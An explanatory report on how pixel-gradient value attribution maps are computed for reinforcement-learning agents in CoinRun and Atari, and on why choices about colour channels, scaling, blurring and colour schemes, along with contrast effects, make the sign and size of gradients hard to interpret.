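# Value attribution maps for reinforcement-learning agents: how pixel gradients are computed and why their sign and size are hard to read

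## Agents that see pixels, and the value estimates they learn

A value attribution map shows how strongly each part of an image affects a reinforcement-learning agent's estimate of its future reward. It usually appears as a tint over the image, such as blue and red patches on a frame from a video game. Researchers usually make one by taking the gradient of the reward estimate with respect to the pixels, a technique from research on image classifiers. They use the maps to find out which things in a scene the estimate depends on. They also use them as evidence about the goal an agent has learned, though this is much harder to infer from a map.

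### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to take good sequences of actions by trial and error. In the standard set-up, which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes in detail, the agent acts, its environment responds with a new observation, and the cycle repeats. For the agents in this report, the observation is an image, stored as an array of pixel intensities. A rule called the policy turns the observation into a probability for each available action, and the agent draws one action from those probabilities. Some actions bring a numerical reward. Nobody tells the agent which actions were correct. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

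Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them, and most designs count a late reward for less than an early one. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the rate: a reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^k times its face value. The value of a state s under a policy π is the average of the discounted total,

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^{2}r_{t+2}+\gamma^{3}r_{t+3}+\cdots\;\big|\;\text{start in } s,\ \text{follow } \pi\,\big],$$

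where r with a subscript is the reward at that time step and the expectation runs over everything that might happen if the agent goes on behaving as π dictates. Nobody can work out this average exactly for a game with an enormous number of possible screens, so a neural network learns to estimate it from the observation. V without the superscript will mean the network's estimate, and it can be wrong.

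By definition, V depends on the agent's own behaviour, so a frame just before a difficult jump has a high value for a skilful agent and a low one for an agent that usually falls. V also counts only future reward. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft that rewards each of 22 achievements only once per game. The agent's V was high at the start of a game and fell to nearly zero as the agent filled its inventory, because there was little reward left to collect.

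### CoinRun

Much of the evidence about value maps comes from CoinRun, a platform game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built it to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching a buzzsaw or a moving enemy along the way kills the character immediately. A level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The agent receives a fixed positive reward for reaching the coin and zero reward otherwise, so there is no penalty for dying.

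A program generates each level from a random seed, so the supply is practically endless. Agents trained on only 100 levels solved about 99% of those levels but 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap almost vanished. An agent trained on enough levels can't rely on memorizing them and has to learn to recognize things that recur, such as saws, walls and coins.

CoinRun later became the first of 16 games in the Procgen Benchmark. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes the games' common format, which has 15 actions and observations of 64 by 64 pixels in red, green and blue. One observation is a list of 12,288 numbers. In the 2018 version of CoinRun, two small squares in the upper left corner of the image encoded the character's horizontal and vertical speed, since a single still frame does not otherwise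 show motion. The pixels in these squares carry information the agent needs, although they depict nothing in the scene.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used the Procgen version, with a reward of 10 for the coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of their training levels, next to a wall. The wall gave no reward, but an agent that reached the coin had always reached the wall too.

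With a single reward, the formula for value becomes very simple. If T is the number of steps until the agent collects the coin, the value of a frame is 10 times the average of γ^T, counting zero for every attempt in which the agent never gets there. CoinRun studies typically set γ to 0.999, and Cobbe and colleagues put the time an optimal agent needs at between 50 and 500 steps. For an agent certain to succeed, the value at the start would then be about 9.5 on the shortest levels and 6.1 on the longest. If the agent dies on half of its attempts, the figure halves. (Langosco and colleagues also rescaled the rewards during training, so the raw output of their network is in different units.)

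Buzzsaws, enemies, ledges and the end wall have no reward of their own, positive or negative, so they can affect the true value only by making the agent less likely to get the coin or by making it get the coin later.

### Actor and critic

The agents in these studies are trained with actor-critic methods. The actor, or policy, chooses actions, and the critic outputs V.

In agents that see images, the policy and the value estimate usually share most of one neural network. In the agents of Langosco and colleagues, the observation first passes through a stack of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image and so respond to a local pattern wherever it occurs. Two smaller networks then use the output of this shared trunk. One produces a single number, V, and the other produces a score for each action, which is converted into a probability. The agent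 has no memory and sees one frame at a time. According to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), features learned for one purpose can help with the other, but the two training objectives may also pull the trunk in different directions.

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. It alternates between playing and learning. In the playing phase the agent runs in many copies of the game for a fixed number of steps (256 in the CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues). The algorithm then compares what happened at each step with what the critic had predicted:

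$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose V is 8.0 before a jump over a buzzsaw and 8.5 after it. No reward has arrived, but δ is 0.999 × 8.5 − 8.0, or about 0.49, so the jump went better than the critic had predicted. If the character hits the saw instead, the level ends, no future reward remains, and δ is −8.0. The game gives no penalty for dying, so this large negative signal to the actor comes from the critic's value estimate.

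For each action the agent took, PPO computes an "advantage" by adding up these differences over the following steps, giving later steps less weight. In the learning phase, it makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, typically 20%. Training also adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error between V and the returns estimated from play. The agent then plays again with the updated network. Langosco and colleagues ran this loop for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels.

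After training, the agent samples its actions from the actor's probabilities and no longer uses the critic, so deleting the output that produces V would not change how it plays. A value attribution map therefore describes a part of the network that shaped the policy during training and still shares a trunk with it, but does not choose actions. Whether the actor and critic depend on the same things in the image has to be tested experimentally.

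### What a gradient measures

A gradient measures only how fast, and in which direction, the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the other inputs stay fixed.

Take an image with only two pixels, whose intensities x₁ and x₂ run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and suppose the critic computes

V = 5 + 4x₁ − 2x₂.

The gradient is the pair of slopes (4, −2). Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises V by 0.4, while brightening the second by the same amount lowers V by 0.2. The sign of each slope gives the direction of the change in V and its absolute size gives the strength, so V is twice as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second.

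For a linear formula like this one, the slopes are the same for every image. A neural network is a different matter. Suppose the critic first computes an intermediate quantity h = 2x₁ − x₂, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and then outputs V = 5 + 2h. (Many networks contain this kind of cut-off, called a rectified linear unit.) For an image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, h is positive and the gradient is (4, −2) as before. For an image with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.8, h would be −0.4, the cut-off sets it to zero, and both slopes are zero as well. The network is the same in both cases but the gradients differ. A gradient belongs to one particular image, and it describes how V behaves in the immediate neighbourhood of that image:

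$$V(x)\approx V(x_0)+\sum_i \left.\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_0}(x_i-x_{0,i}).$$

Here x₀ is the actual observation, x is a slightly altered one, and i runs over every pixel and channel. The approximation gets worse as x moves away from x₀, and it may not hold for a change as large as removing a whole coin.

Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass, whereas nudging each input in turn and rerunning the network would take more than 12,000 runs for a CoinRun frame. It uses the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes along a chain of computations. In the small example, V changes by 2 for each unit of h, and h changes by 2 for each unit of x₁, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. For x₂ the product is 2 × (−1) = −2. In a large network, the procedure starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, adding up the contributions wherever several paths meet. Training uses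 the same procedure to work out how to adjust the network's weights. To make a map, the researcher holds the weights fixed and carries the calculation all the way back to the image. The result is a pixel gradient for each of the 12,288 inputs, which amounts to three signed numbers at every position on the screen. These numbers need some processing before anyone can view them as a picture.

### From image classifiers to game-playing agents

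The best-known starting point is Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, although they credit an earlier group with a similar idea in 2010. They took a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and computed the gradient of one class's score, such as "dog", with respect to the pixels. They reasoned that the pixels with the largest gradients need to change least to affect the score most, and that these pixels should lie on the object, which to a fair extent they did. With some further processing, the maps located objects well enough for an entry in a 2013 competition. Its error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on the objects' locations.

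Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to agents that play Atari games. Their network had separate streams for the value of a state and the relative advantage of each action, and they mapped the absolute gradient of each. In the driving game Enduro, the value stream was sensitive to the score display and the road, especially near the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream had little sensitivity to the image until a car was directly ahead. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps generally poor in quality and made perturbation maps instead, blurring one small region of the frame at a time and recording how much the outputs of the actor and the critic changed. In 2020, researchers traced the value estimate V of an agent playing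 the game CoinRun back to a hidden layer instead of to the pixels. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published pixel-gradient maps for CoinRun alongside experiments in which they moved the coin.

Gradient maps are still in use. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) computes them for both actor and critic to compare how much of the screen affects each. Maps of this kind are also called saliency maps, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their role in the study of agents so far as mainly exploratory. Instead of using maps, Naderi and colleagues change one thing in the game, such as an inventory item, and observe how V changes. Methods that look for the change in input that would change an output remain under-represented in the field, according to Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which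 covers more than 250 papers.

Suppose a gradient map of a CoinRun frame shows a strong patch of colour on the coin. The coin is the game's only source of reward, and the agent has learned to reach it on nearly every training level. Does the patch mean that the agent's goal is to get the coin?

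## From a gradient to a coloured map

The pixel gradient has three signed numbers at every position, but a map shows only one colour there. Researchers convert the numbers to a colour in several steps, most of which allow more than one reasonable choice. The same gradients can produce a bright patch under one set of choices and no patch under another, so readers need to know which choices produced the patch of colour on the coin before they can interpret it.

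### The steps in order

This pseudocode follows the recipe that Langosco and colleagues used for CoinRun:

```
V = critic(observation)                  # forward pass: one number
g = gradient of V w.r.t. observation     # backward pass: 64 x 64 x 3 slopes
m = average of g over the 3 channels     # 64 x 64 signed numbers
m = m / largest absolute value in m      # now between -1 and +1
m = gaussian_blur(m, size=5, sigma=5)    # mixes each pixel with its neighbours
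draw the observation
tint it red where m < 0 and blue where m > 0, more strongly for larger |m|
```

In the forward pass, the network computes V from the frame. Langosco and colleagues used a network design called Impala. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* describes its basic form, in which three blocks of convolutional layers each halve the width and height of the image. A 64 by 64 pixel frame becomes an 8 by 8 grid with 32 features at each position, and further layers reduce these 2,048 numbers to V. The software keeps the intermediate results because the backward pass needs them.

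The backward pass runs through the same layers in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues spelled out what happens at each kind of layer:

- A convolutional layer passes the gradient back through a flipped copy of its filter.
- A rectified linear unit passes the gradient back only where its input was positive.
- A max-pooling layer, which shrinks the image by keeping only the largest value in each small window, sends the whole gradient to the position that held this value and nothing to the others.

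Two adjacent pixels of the same coin can therefore end up with very different gradients, which can make a raw map look speckled.

V is a single number, so mapping it doesn't require first picking one of several scores, unlike mapping a classifier or a policy.

### Three recipes

Here $g_{ijc}$ is the slope of the output with respect to colour channel c of the pixel in row i and column j. For an agent whose input is several greyscale frames at once, $g_{ijk}$ is the slope with respect to the same pixel in frame k.

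| Recipe | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues, image classifiers | $M_{ij}=\max_c \lvert g_{ijc}\rvert$ | One unsigned map |
| Wang and colleagues, Atari agents | $M_{ijk}=\lvert g_{ijk}\rvert$ | One unsigned map per frame |
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | $a_{ij}=\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_c g_{ijc}$, then $M=\mathrm{blur}\big(a/\max_{ij}\lvert a_{ij}\rvert\big)$ | One signed, blurred map |

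Taking the maximum over the channels is largely a convention. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, concede that it may seem arbitrary but note that almost every later paper on such maps has followed it. Simonyan and colleagues also smoothed their maps slightly by averaging ten maps computed on cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

Wang and colleagues call their quantity the absolute Jacobian. A Jacobian is a table of the slopes of each of a function's outputs with respect to each of its inputs. For a single output such as V, it contains the same numbers as the gradient. Their frames are greyscale, so they have no colour channels to combine. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) used the same quantity for both the value and the policy of agents in a shooting game.

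Of the three methods, only that of Langosco and colleagues keeps the sign. But they found the sign hard to interpret and relied on the strength of the colour instead, so it matters what that strength measures after averaging, scaling and blurring.

### Combining the colour channels

Suppose a pixel's gradients are +0.9 for red, −0.6 for green and −0.3 for blue. Their average is 0, so the pixel is blank on a map made by averaging. The rule of Simonyan and colleagues instead takes the largest absolute value, which is 0.9, so the same pixel may be among the brightest on a map made that way.

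Both numbers are correct, but the average measures only how V responds when all three channels brighten together. Raising each channel by 0.01 changes V by 0.009 − 0.006 − 0.003, which is 0. But raising red by 0.01 and lowering green by 0.01 makes the pixel redder and raises V by 0.015. A critic that recognized coins by their hue could therefore depend on them heavily, yet the coins would show only faintly on an averaged map.

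*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) compares four other ways to combine the channels when making maps for a network that detects damaged grain. The table applies these four, and a sum of absolute values, to the example pixel.

| Rule | Result for (+0.9, −0.6, −0.3) |
|---|---|
| Average | 0 |
| Largest signed value | +0.9 |
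| Largest absolute value | 0.9 |
| Root mean square | 0.65 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.8 |

The largest signed value can be misleading. For gradients of −0.9, +0.1 and +0.1, it is +0.1, so a pixel with a strong negative gradient looks weakly positive.

Popular software packages also differ on this point. Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods, sums the channels and then by default takes the absolute value, so the example pixel comes out as 0. An example in *Visualizing Results*, part of the documentation for another library, Zennit, takes absolute values first and then sums them, which gives 1.8. A caption could describe either picture as a map of absolute gradients.

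### Scaling

The size of a raw gradient depends on the units of V, so rescaling the rewards changes it. It also depends on how the software stores the image. If intensities run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every gradient is 255 times smaller. Dividing a map by its largest absolute value removes these scale factors and spreads the values over the available range of colour.

Dividing by each frame's largest gradient also makes maps of different frames impossible to compare. Suppose the gradient on a coin is 0.2 in both frame A and frame B. If the largest gradient is 0.8 in frame A and 0.2 in frame B, the coin appears at a quarter of full strength in A and at full strength in B. The coin looks four times as influential in B, although V is equally sensitive to it in both frames. Even a frame in which V barely responds to anything has at least one pixel at full strength. Captum displays a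 warning that the picture may be misleading when the number it divides by is below 0.00001.

As a remedy, Tětková and colleagues propose dividing all the maps in a set by one shared number, such as the largest value in the set. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tried this for game-playing agents by normalizing over an entire video. In *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where an image classifier detects a chosen concept, scaling each image separately substantially increased the apparent activation on images that did not contain the concept.

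A shared scale has a drawback too, since it leaves frames with small gradients almost blank. A separate scale for each frame is fine for finding which part of one frame matters most, but you need a shared scale to tell whether the coin matters more before a jump than after it.

Some researchers rank the pixels instead. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps only the pixels with the largest gradients of its value function and masks the rest. This avoids choosing a scale, but some pixels always rank highest, however small their gradients are.

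### Capping outliers

A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest. If one stray pixel has a gradient of 10 and the pixels of a coin have gradients of 0.5, dividing by the maximum leaves the coin barely visible, at 5% of full strength. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warn in *SmoothGrad* that this can make maps almost entirely black, so they cap values at the 99th percentile before scaling the map. If the 99th percentile in the example is 1, the coin rises to 50%.

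The drawback of a cap is that the strongest pixels all get the same colour. A cap at the 99th percentile affects about 41 of the 4,096 pixels in a CoinRun frame, roughly the area of a 6 by 6 square. If a coin and part of a buzzsaw are both in this group, the map can't show which has the larger gradient.

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* applies such a cap to each frame and then classifies every pixel above a tenth of the capped maximum as attended to by the network. In the space-shooter game Starpilot, the pixels above this threshold for V covered large parts of the scene. The coverage depends partly on the cap, because a lower cap also lowers the threshold, so more pixels exceed it.

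Captum's default cap targets the highest values that together make up 2% of the map's total, rather than a fixed share of the pixels. If the strongest pixel holds more than 2% of the total, the code sets the cap to that pixel's own value, so nothing changes. On a CoinRun frame, this happens when one pixel is more than about 82 times as strong as the average, which is when a cap would be most useful.

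### Blurring and cancellation

A Gaussian blur replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The kernel size sets the width of the neighbourhood, here a square of 5 by 5 pixels. Sigma (σ) sets how quickly the weights fall with distance d from the centre:

$$w(d)\propto e^{-d^{2}/2\sigma^{2}}.$$

With a sigma of 5, the weights hardly fall within such a small square. A corner is two pixels across and two pixels down from the centre, so d² is 8 and its weight is e^(−8/50), or about 85% of the centre's. The blur is therefore almost a plain average of 25 pixels. Near the border of the frame, some of the 25 positions fall outside it. PyTorch's *gaussian_blur*, a standard implementation, fills them with a mirror image of the pixels inside the frame, so some pixels near the border count twice.

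Blurring makes a speckled map easier to look at, but it favours large areas over small ones. A pixel at +1 surrounded by zeros drops to about 0.04, while the middle of a wide area at +0.2 stays at 0.2 and now looks more than four times as strong. Langosco and colleagues divide by the maximum before they blur, so the strongest value on the finished map can be well below 1.

Blurring also makes opposite signs cancel. Take a row of five pixels with the values 0, +1, −1, 0 and 0. Their plain average is 0. If the researcher takes absolute values first, the row becomes 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and its average is 0.4. (The exact Gaussian weights give −0.004 and 0.41.)

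Such patterns are likely because image-processing networks often learn to detect edges by comparing a pixel with its neighbours. Rosynski and colleagues describe a textbook edge detector that gives a weight of 4 to one pixel and −1 to each of the four pixels next to it. If the gradient around a point has this shape, blurring the signed values gives about 0.003 at the centre, while taking absolute values before blurring gives about 0.34. An outline that strongly affects V can therefore almost vanish from a signed map.

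In general, if $w_p$ is the weight of pixel p and $a_p$ its value before blurring, then

$$\Big|\sum_p w_p a_p\Big|\;\le\;\sum_p w_p\,|a_p|,$$

and the two sides are equal only if none of the values in the neighbourhood have opposite signs. The left side is what a reader sees on the maps of Langosco and colleagues after deciding to ignore the colours and look only at their strength. It is the size of the net effect on V of brightening a whole patch, in all three channels at once. On a map made with the recipe of Simonyan and colleagues, "magnitude" means the size of the strongest single slope at one pixel. A strong patch on a signed, blurred map means that there are sizeable gradients underneath. A weak patch may mean that the gradients are small, or that they are large and cancel.

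SmoothGrad, a method from Smilkov and colleagues, smooths a map without mixing neighbouring pixels, so outlines stay in place. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps. They average because the gradient at a pixel can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They judged the maps best with noise of about 10% to 20% of the intensity range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Gradients of opposite sign can still cancel, so a pixel whose gradient is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half averages to 0. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* used 20 copies and took the absolute value only after averaging.

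Taking absolute values doesn't always improve attributions. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) tested several ways of processing attributions for heart recordings. Absolute values worked best on standard 12-lead recordings. But when the researchers transferred these attributions to a three-dimensional reconstruction of the heart's activity, taking absolute values lowered one measure of agreement, a rank correlation, to −0.07.

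### Stacked frames

Unlike the CoinRun agents, Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together, which lets them detect motion. With greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, the gradient contains 28,224 slopes, four for each position on the screen.

Rosynski and colleagues normally showed the map for the latest frame only, which is easy to read but hides any influence of the earlier frames. Averaging the signed gradients over the stack would be worse because they can cancel. A critic that responds to motion has to compare frames, so a pixel might have a gradient of +0.7 in the latest frame and −0.7 in the one before, giving an average of 0. Rosynski and colleagues point out this kind of cancellation for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network.

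Showing one map per frame, side by side, loses no information. If there is room for only one map, taking the largest absolute value across the frames at each pixel preserves strong gradients but hides their sign and which frame they came from.

### Colour

The colours have no agreed meaning. Langosco and colleagues use red for negative values, as does Captum's signed display, and blue for positive ones. Zennit's default scheme uses red for positive values and blue for negative ones. A reader used to one scheme could easily read a map in another backwards.

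For their Atari maps, Wang and colleagues put the greyscale frame into the green and blue channels of an image and the absolute gradient into the red channel, so the red channel shows the gradient's size but not its sign. The tint depends on the background as well as the gradient. A large gradient looks red on a dark part of the frame and nearly white on a bright part.

Min-max scaling, a common method, assigns 0 to the smallest value in a map and 1 to the largest. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for image classifiers, applies it to absolute values, so the weakest pixels end up at the bottom of the scale. With signed values, the position of zero depends on the smallest and largest values. In an example from Zennit's documentation, the values run from −0.5 to +1.0, so min-max scaling puts zero a third of the way up the scale. On a blue-white-red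 scheme, pixels with no influence then come out pale blue, and the map looks mostly negative. Scaling symmetrically, from −1.0 to +1.0, keeps zero white.

Pixels with zero gradient appear mid-grey on a black-to-white scale, even with symmetric scaling, and Llorente and colleagues warn that this makes these pixels look important. They instead draw two maps, one for positive gradients and one for negative ones, with zero at the bottom of each map's scale.

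A number is sometimes more useful than a colour. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up the values of all pixels belonging to each object, such as the ball or the paddle in Pong, and averages the sums over many inputs. The sum depends on the object's size, so a wall of 200 pixels at 0.1 each scores 20 while a coin of 25 pixels at 0.6 each scores 15, even though each coin pixel has six times the influence. The study therefore compares the same objects across different agents and stages of training.

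### What a published map should state

Anyone can recolour a finished map if they know its colour scale. They can't undo the averaging, the cap or the blur, so a reader who has only the picture can't recover the gradients behind it. The caption or the methods section should give:

- the output that the researchers differentiated and, for a stack, which frames the map covers
- the rule for combining colour channels
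- the step at which they took absolute values, if they did
- the number they divided by, whether it was the same for all frames, and any cap
- the type of smoothing and its settings, and whether it came before or after scaling
- the colour scale, including the colour of zero

Langosco and colleagues' caption covers most of this, so readers can reconstruct their recipe and work out how it treats opposite signs. Publishing the raw gradients would help even more. For one CoinRun frame they take up about 49 kilobytes at standard precision, and anyone who has them can apply all three recipes and see whether the coin stands out in each.

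## Why a positive pixel gradient does not mean good

On the maps that Langosco and colleagues made for CoinRun, some buzzsaws are blue, the colour for positive gradients. A buzzsaw can only hurt the agent's prospects, but it can appear blue even when neither the critic nor the person who made the map has made a mistake.

A positive pixel gradient means that V would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter and every other pixel stayed the same. But someone looking at the map usually wants to know whether V would be higher or lower without the buzzsaw. Removing the saw would change many pixels by a lot, and the gradient describes only small changes.

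Researchers sometimes blur this distinction when they describe their maps. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) maps a network that finds blood vessels in medical scans, and describes a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) with a negative gradient as one that lowers the network's output for "vessel". Strictly, a negative gradient means that brightening the voxel would lower the output, but the voxel at its current brightness might be raising it. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) labels positive attributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news" in its maps for CoinRun. But those attributions belong to features in a hidden layer, many of which detect whole objects, so the labels don't apply to pixels.

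### A hazard that the critic detects by contrast

Suppose a critic recognizes a hazard by how much it stands out from its background. Let p be the brightness of the hazard and b the brightness of the background, both between 0 and 1, and let

$$V = V_0-(p-b)^2,$$

where V₀ is the estimate for the same scene with no visible hazard. Because of the square, a dark saw on a light wall lowers V just as much as a light saw on a dark wall. The slopes are

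$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial p}=-2(p-b),\qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial b}=+2(p-b).$$

| | p | b | Effect of the hazard on V | Gradient at the hazard | Gradient at the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hazard, light background | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.25 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Bright hazard, dark background | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.25 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

Both hazards lower V by 0.25, yet their gradients have opposite signs. Brightening the dark hazard from 0.2 to 0.3 makes it blend in more, so the penalty shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16 and V rises. Brightening the bright hazard from 0.8 to 0.9 makes it stand out more, so the penalty grows to 0.36 and V falls.

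For a coin that the critic detects in the same way, V = V₀ + (p − b)², which reverses every sign. A bright coin and a dark hazard both have a gradient of +1.0, and a dark coin and a bright hazard both have −1.0. In this model, the sign at an object depends both on whether the object raises or lowers V and on whether it is brighter or darker than its background, and a map shows only the combined result. If an enemy walks from a light part of the background to a dark part, its colour on the map can flip even though it is just as dangerous.

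Neural networks don't usually square values, but they can get the same effect with two rectified linear units. One outputs p − b when p > b, the other outputs b − p when b > p, and each outputs zero otherwise. If the critic subtracts both from V₀, it gets V₀ − |p − b|, whose gradients have the same signs as in the table.

In a real frame, the background is many pixels. If b is the average of the four pixels next to the hazard, each gets a quarter of the background's slope. The dark hazard then has +1.0 in the centre and −0.25 on each of its four neighbours, which looks like a blue dot in a red ring. For the bright hazard, the colours are reversed. This is the pattern of the edge detector described earlier, so blurring can make a small object nearly vanish from the map. A large object still shows as a patch of one colour with a border of the other.

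Contrast could explain the blue buzzsaws, but Langosco and colleagues did not establish the cause. Correlations between features in the training levels could also cause unexpected gradient signs.

### Images in which brightness has a fixed meaning

Smilkov and colleagues proposed the contrast explanation for image classifiers in 2017. They pointed out that a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a darker background a positive one. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, and positive gradients mark evidence for the class. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, objects vary in colour and lighting, and maps of absolute gradients looked clearer. They offered contrast as one possible reason for this difference. They judged the maps by eye, since nobody knows what a correct map of these networks would look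 like.

The sign of a pixel gradient is readable on MNIST because brightening a pixel adds a bit of ink to the digit. Most of a CoinRun frame is more like an ImageNet image, because brightening a buzzsaw slightly does not make it more or less of a buzzsaw. The exceptions are the two squares that encode the character's speed in the original version of the game. According to Hilton and colleagues, the left square goes from black when the character moves left at full speed to white when it moves right at full speed. The other square goes from black for falling to white for rising. A positive gradient on the whole left square would mean that V would be higher if the character appeared to be moving faster to the right. A researcher can test this by changing the character's speed.

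### Slopes that flip when the image barely changes

Contrast changes the gradient's sign in a predictable way, but Smilkov and colleagues also found gradient changes that look random. They gradually added a faint pattern of random noise to a photograph. The original and final images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly. Yet the gradients for a single pixel's red, green and blue channels changed significantly, even relative to the largest gradient in the image.

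This can happen because a function can have steep slopes without going up or down very far. Add a tiny ripple to the hazard detector:

$$V=V_0-(p-b)^2+0.002\,\sin(1000\,p).$$

The ripple never changes V by more than 0.002, but its slope is 2 cos(1000p), which swings between −2 and +2 and completes a full cycle whenever p changes by about 0.006. At the dark hazard, where the contrast term gives a slope of +1.0, the total slope can be anything from about −1 to +3, so a difference in brightness too small to see can switch the pixel between red and blue.

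*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) treats a network's output as a sum of waves. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, so rapid ripples that hardly affect the output can dominate the map.

SmoothGrad, the averaging method of Smilkov and colleagues, reduces this problem. If M(x) is the gradient map of image x, the smoothed map is

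$$\hat M(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where n is the number of noisy copies and each ε is a fresh pattern of random noise with standard deviation σ. In the ripple example, noise with a σ of 0.1 spreads the copies over many cycles of the ripple. With 50 copies, its contribution to the average shrinks from as much as 2 to typically about 0.2.

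The +1.0 from the contrast term remains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the signed average, taken over all possible noise, is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Smoothing the hazard detector turns (p − b)² into (p − b)² + 2σ². The added constant doesn't change the slope, so the dark hazard stays blue and the bright one stays red however many noisy copies the researcher uses.

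Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual one. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that the sign of this average can depend on how much of the path it covers. They concluded that the sign need not match the sign of the contribution. They prefer to square the gradients before averaging, which discards the sign.

Still, the sign carries some information. The method in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) moves from a black image to the actual one in 200 steps. At each step, it divides the change in the output among the pixels, giving larger shares to pixels with larger squared gradients. The paper also tests a variant that gives each share the sign of the pixel's gradient at that step. In this variant, the shares cancelled out for pixels whose sign kept changing and built up to a large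 total for pixels with a steady sign.

On six image classifiers, the variant's maps matched object outlines better, raising a standard measure of overlap from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25. Myana and colleagues attribute this to gradient signs being steadier on objects than on backgrounds. But the variant was worse at picking out the pixels that restore a classifier's confidence, and its maps changed more when the image changed slightly. A steady sign is also no easier to read as good or bad. For example, a dark hazard that stays darker than its background has a steady positive gradient.

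### Positive and negative gradients in Atari agents

Rosynski and colleagues examined the signs in attribution maps of game-playing agents. They trained four kinds of agent and tested them on Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots fish and rescues divers. Two kinds learned a value for each action, and the other two were actor-critic agents. One kind in each pair had a memory. They compared plain gradients with five other methods, colouring positive values green and negative values red.

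The plain gradients picked out some meaningful features, such as the area of the Breakout screen where the ball can break through the bricks and score many points. But they were very noisy, and the noise often mixed with the important features. Rosynski and colleagues considered plain gradients a poor tool for debugging agents.

Guided backpropagation gave much cleaner maps. In Seaquest, the maps of the best agent, which scored 9,521 points, were positive on objects and negative around them. The critic of another agent produced the same pattern around the ball in Breakout. Better agents had maps with a stronger transition from positive to negative. Rosynski and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned something like an edge detector, but for whole objects.

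These rings look just like those of the contrast detector. Rosynski and colleagues reported them only for guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back. Only positive signals reach the first layer of filters, so the negative values on the map must come from negative weights in those filters. The rings therefore suggest that the first layer responds to contrast, but they don't show that the true gradient of V has the same rings.

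The signs also depended on time. One Breakout agent took four frames as input. In its maps for the earlier frames, the gradients were positive where the ball had been and strongly negative around its current position. The network was probably detecting motion. Brightening an earlier frame where the ball was at that time strengthens the evidence for its path, while brightening it where the ball had not yet arrived contradicts that evidence. The signs therefore don't mean that the ball was good in one place and bad in the other.

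Rosynski and colleagues found that scaling each frame separately made the maps flash between frames. With one scale for the whole video, the changes were smoother, and states the agent had rarely visited were recognizable by their weaker gradients.

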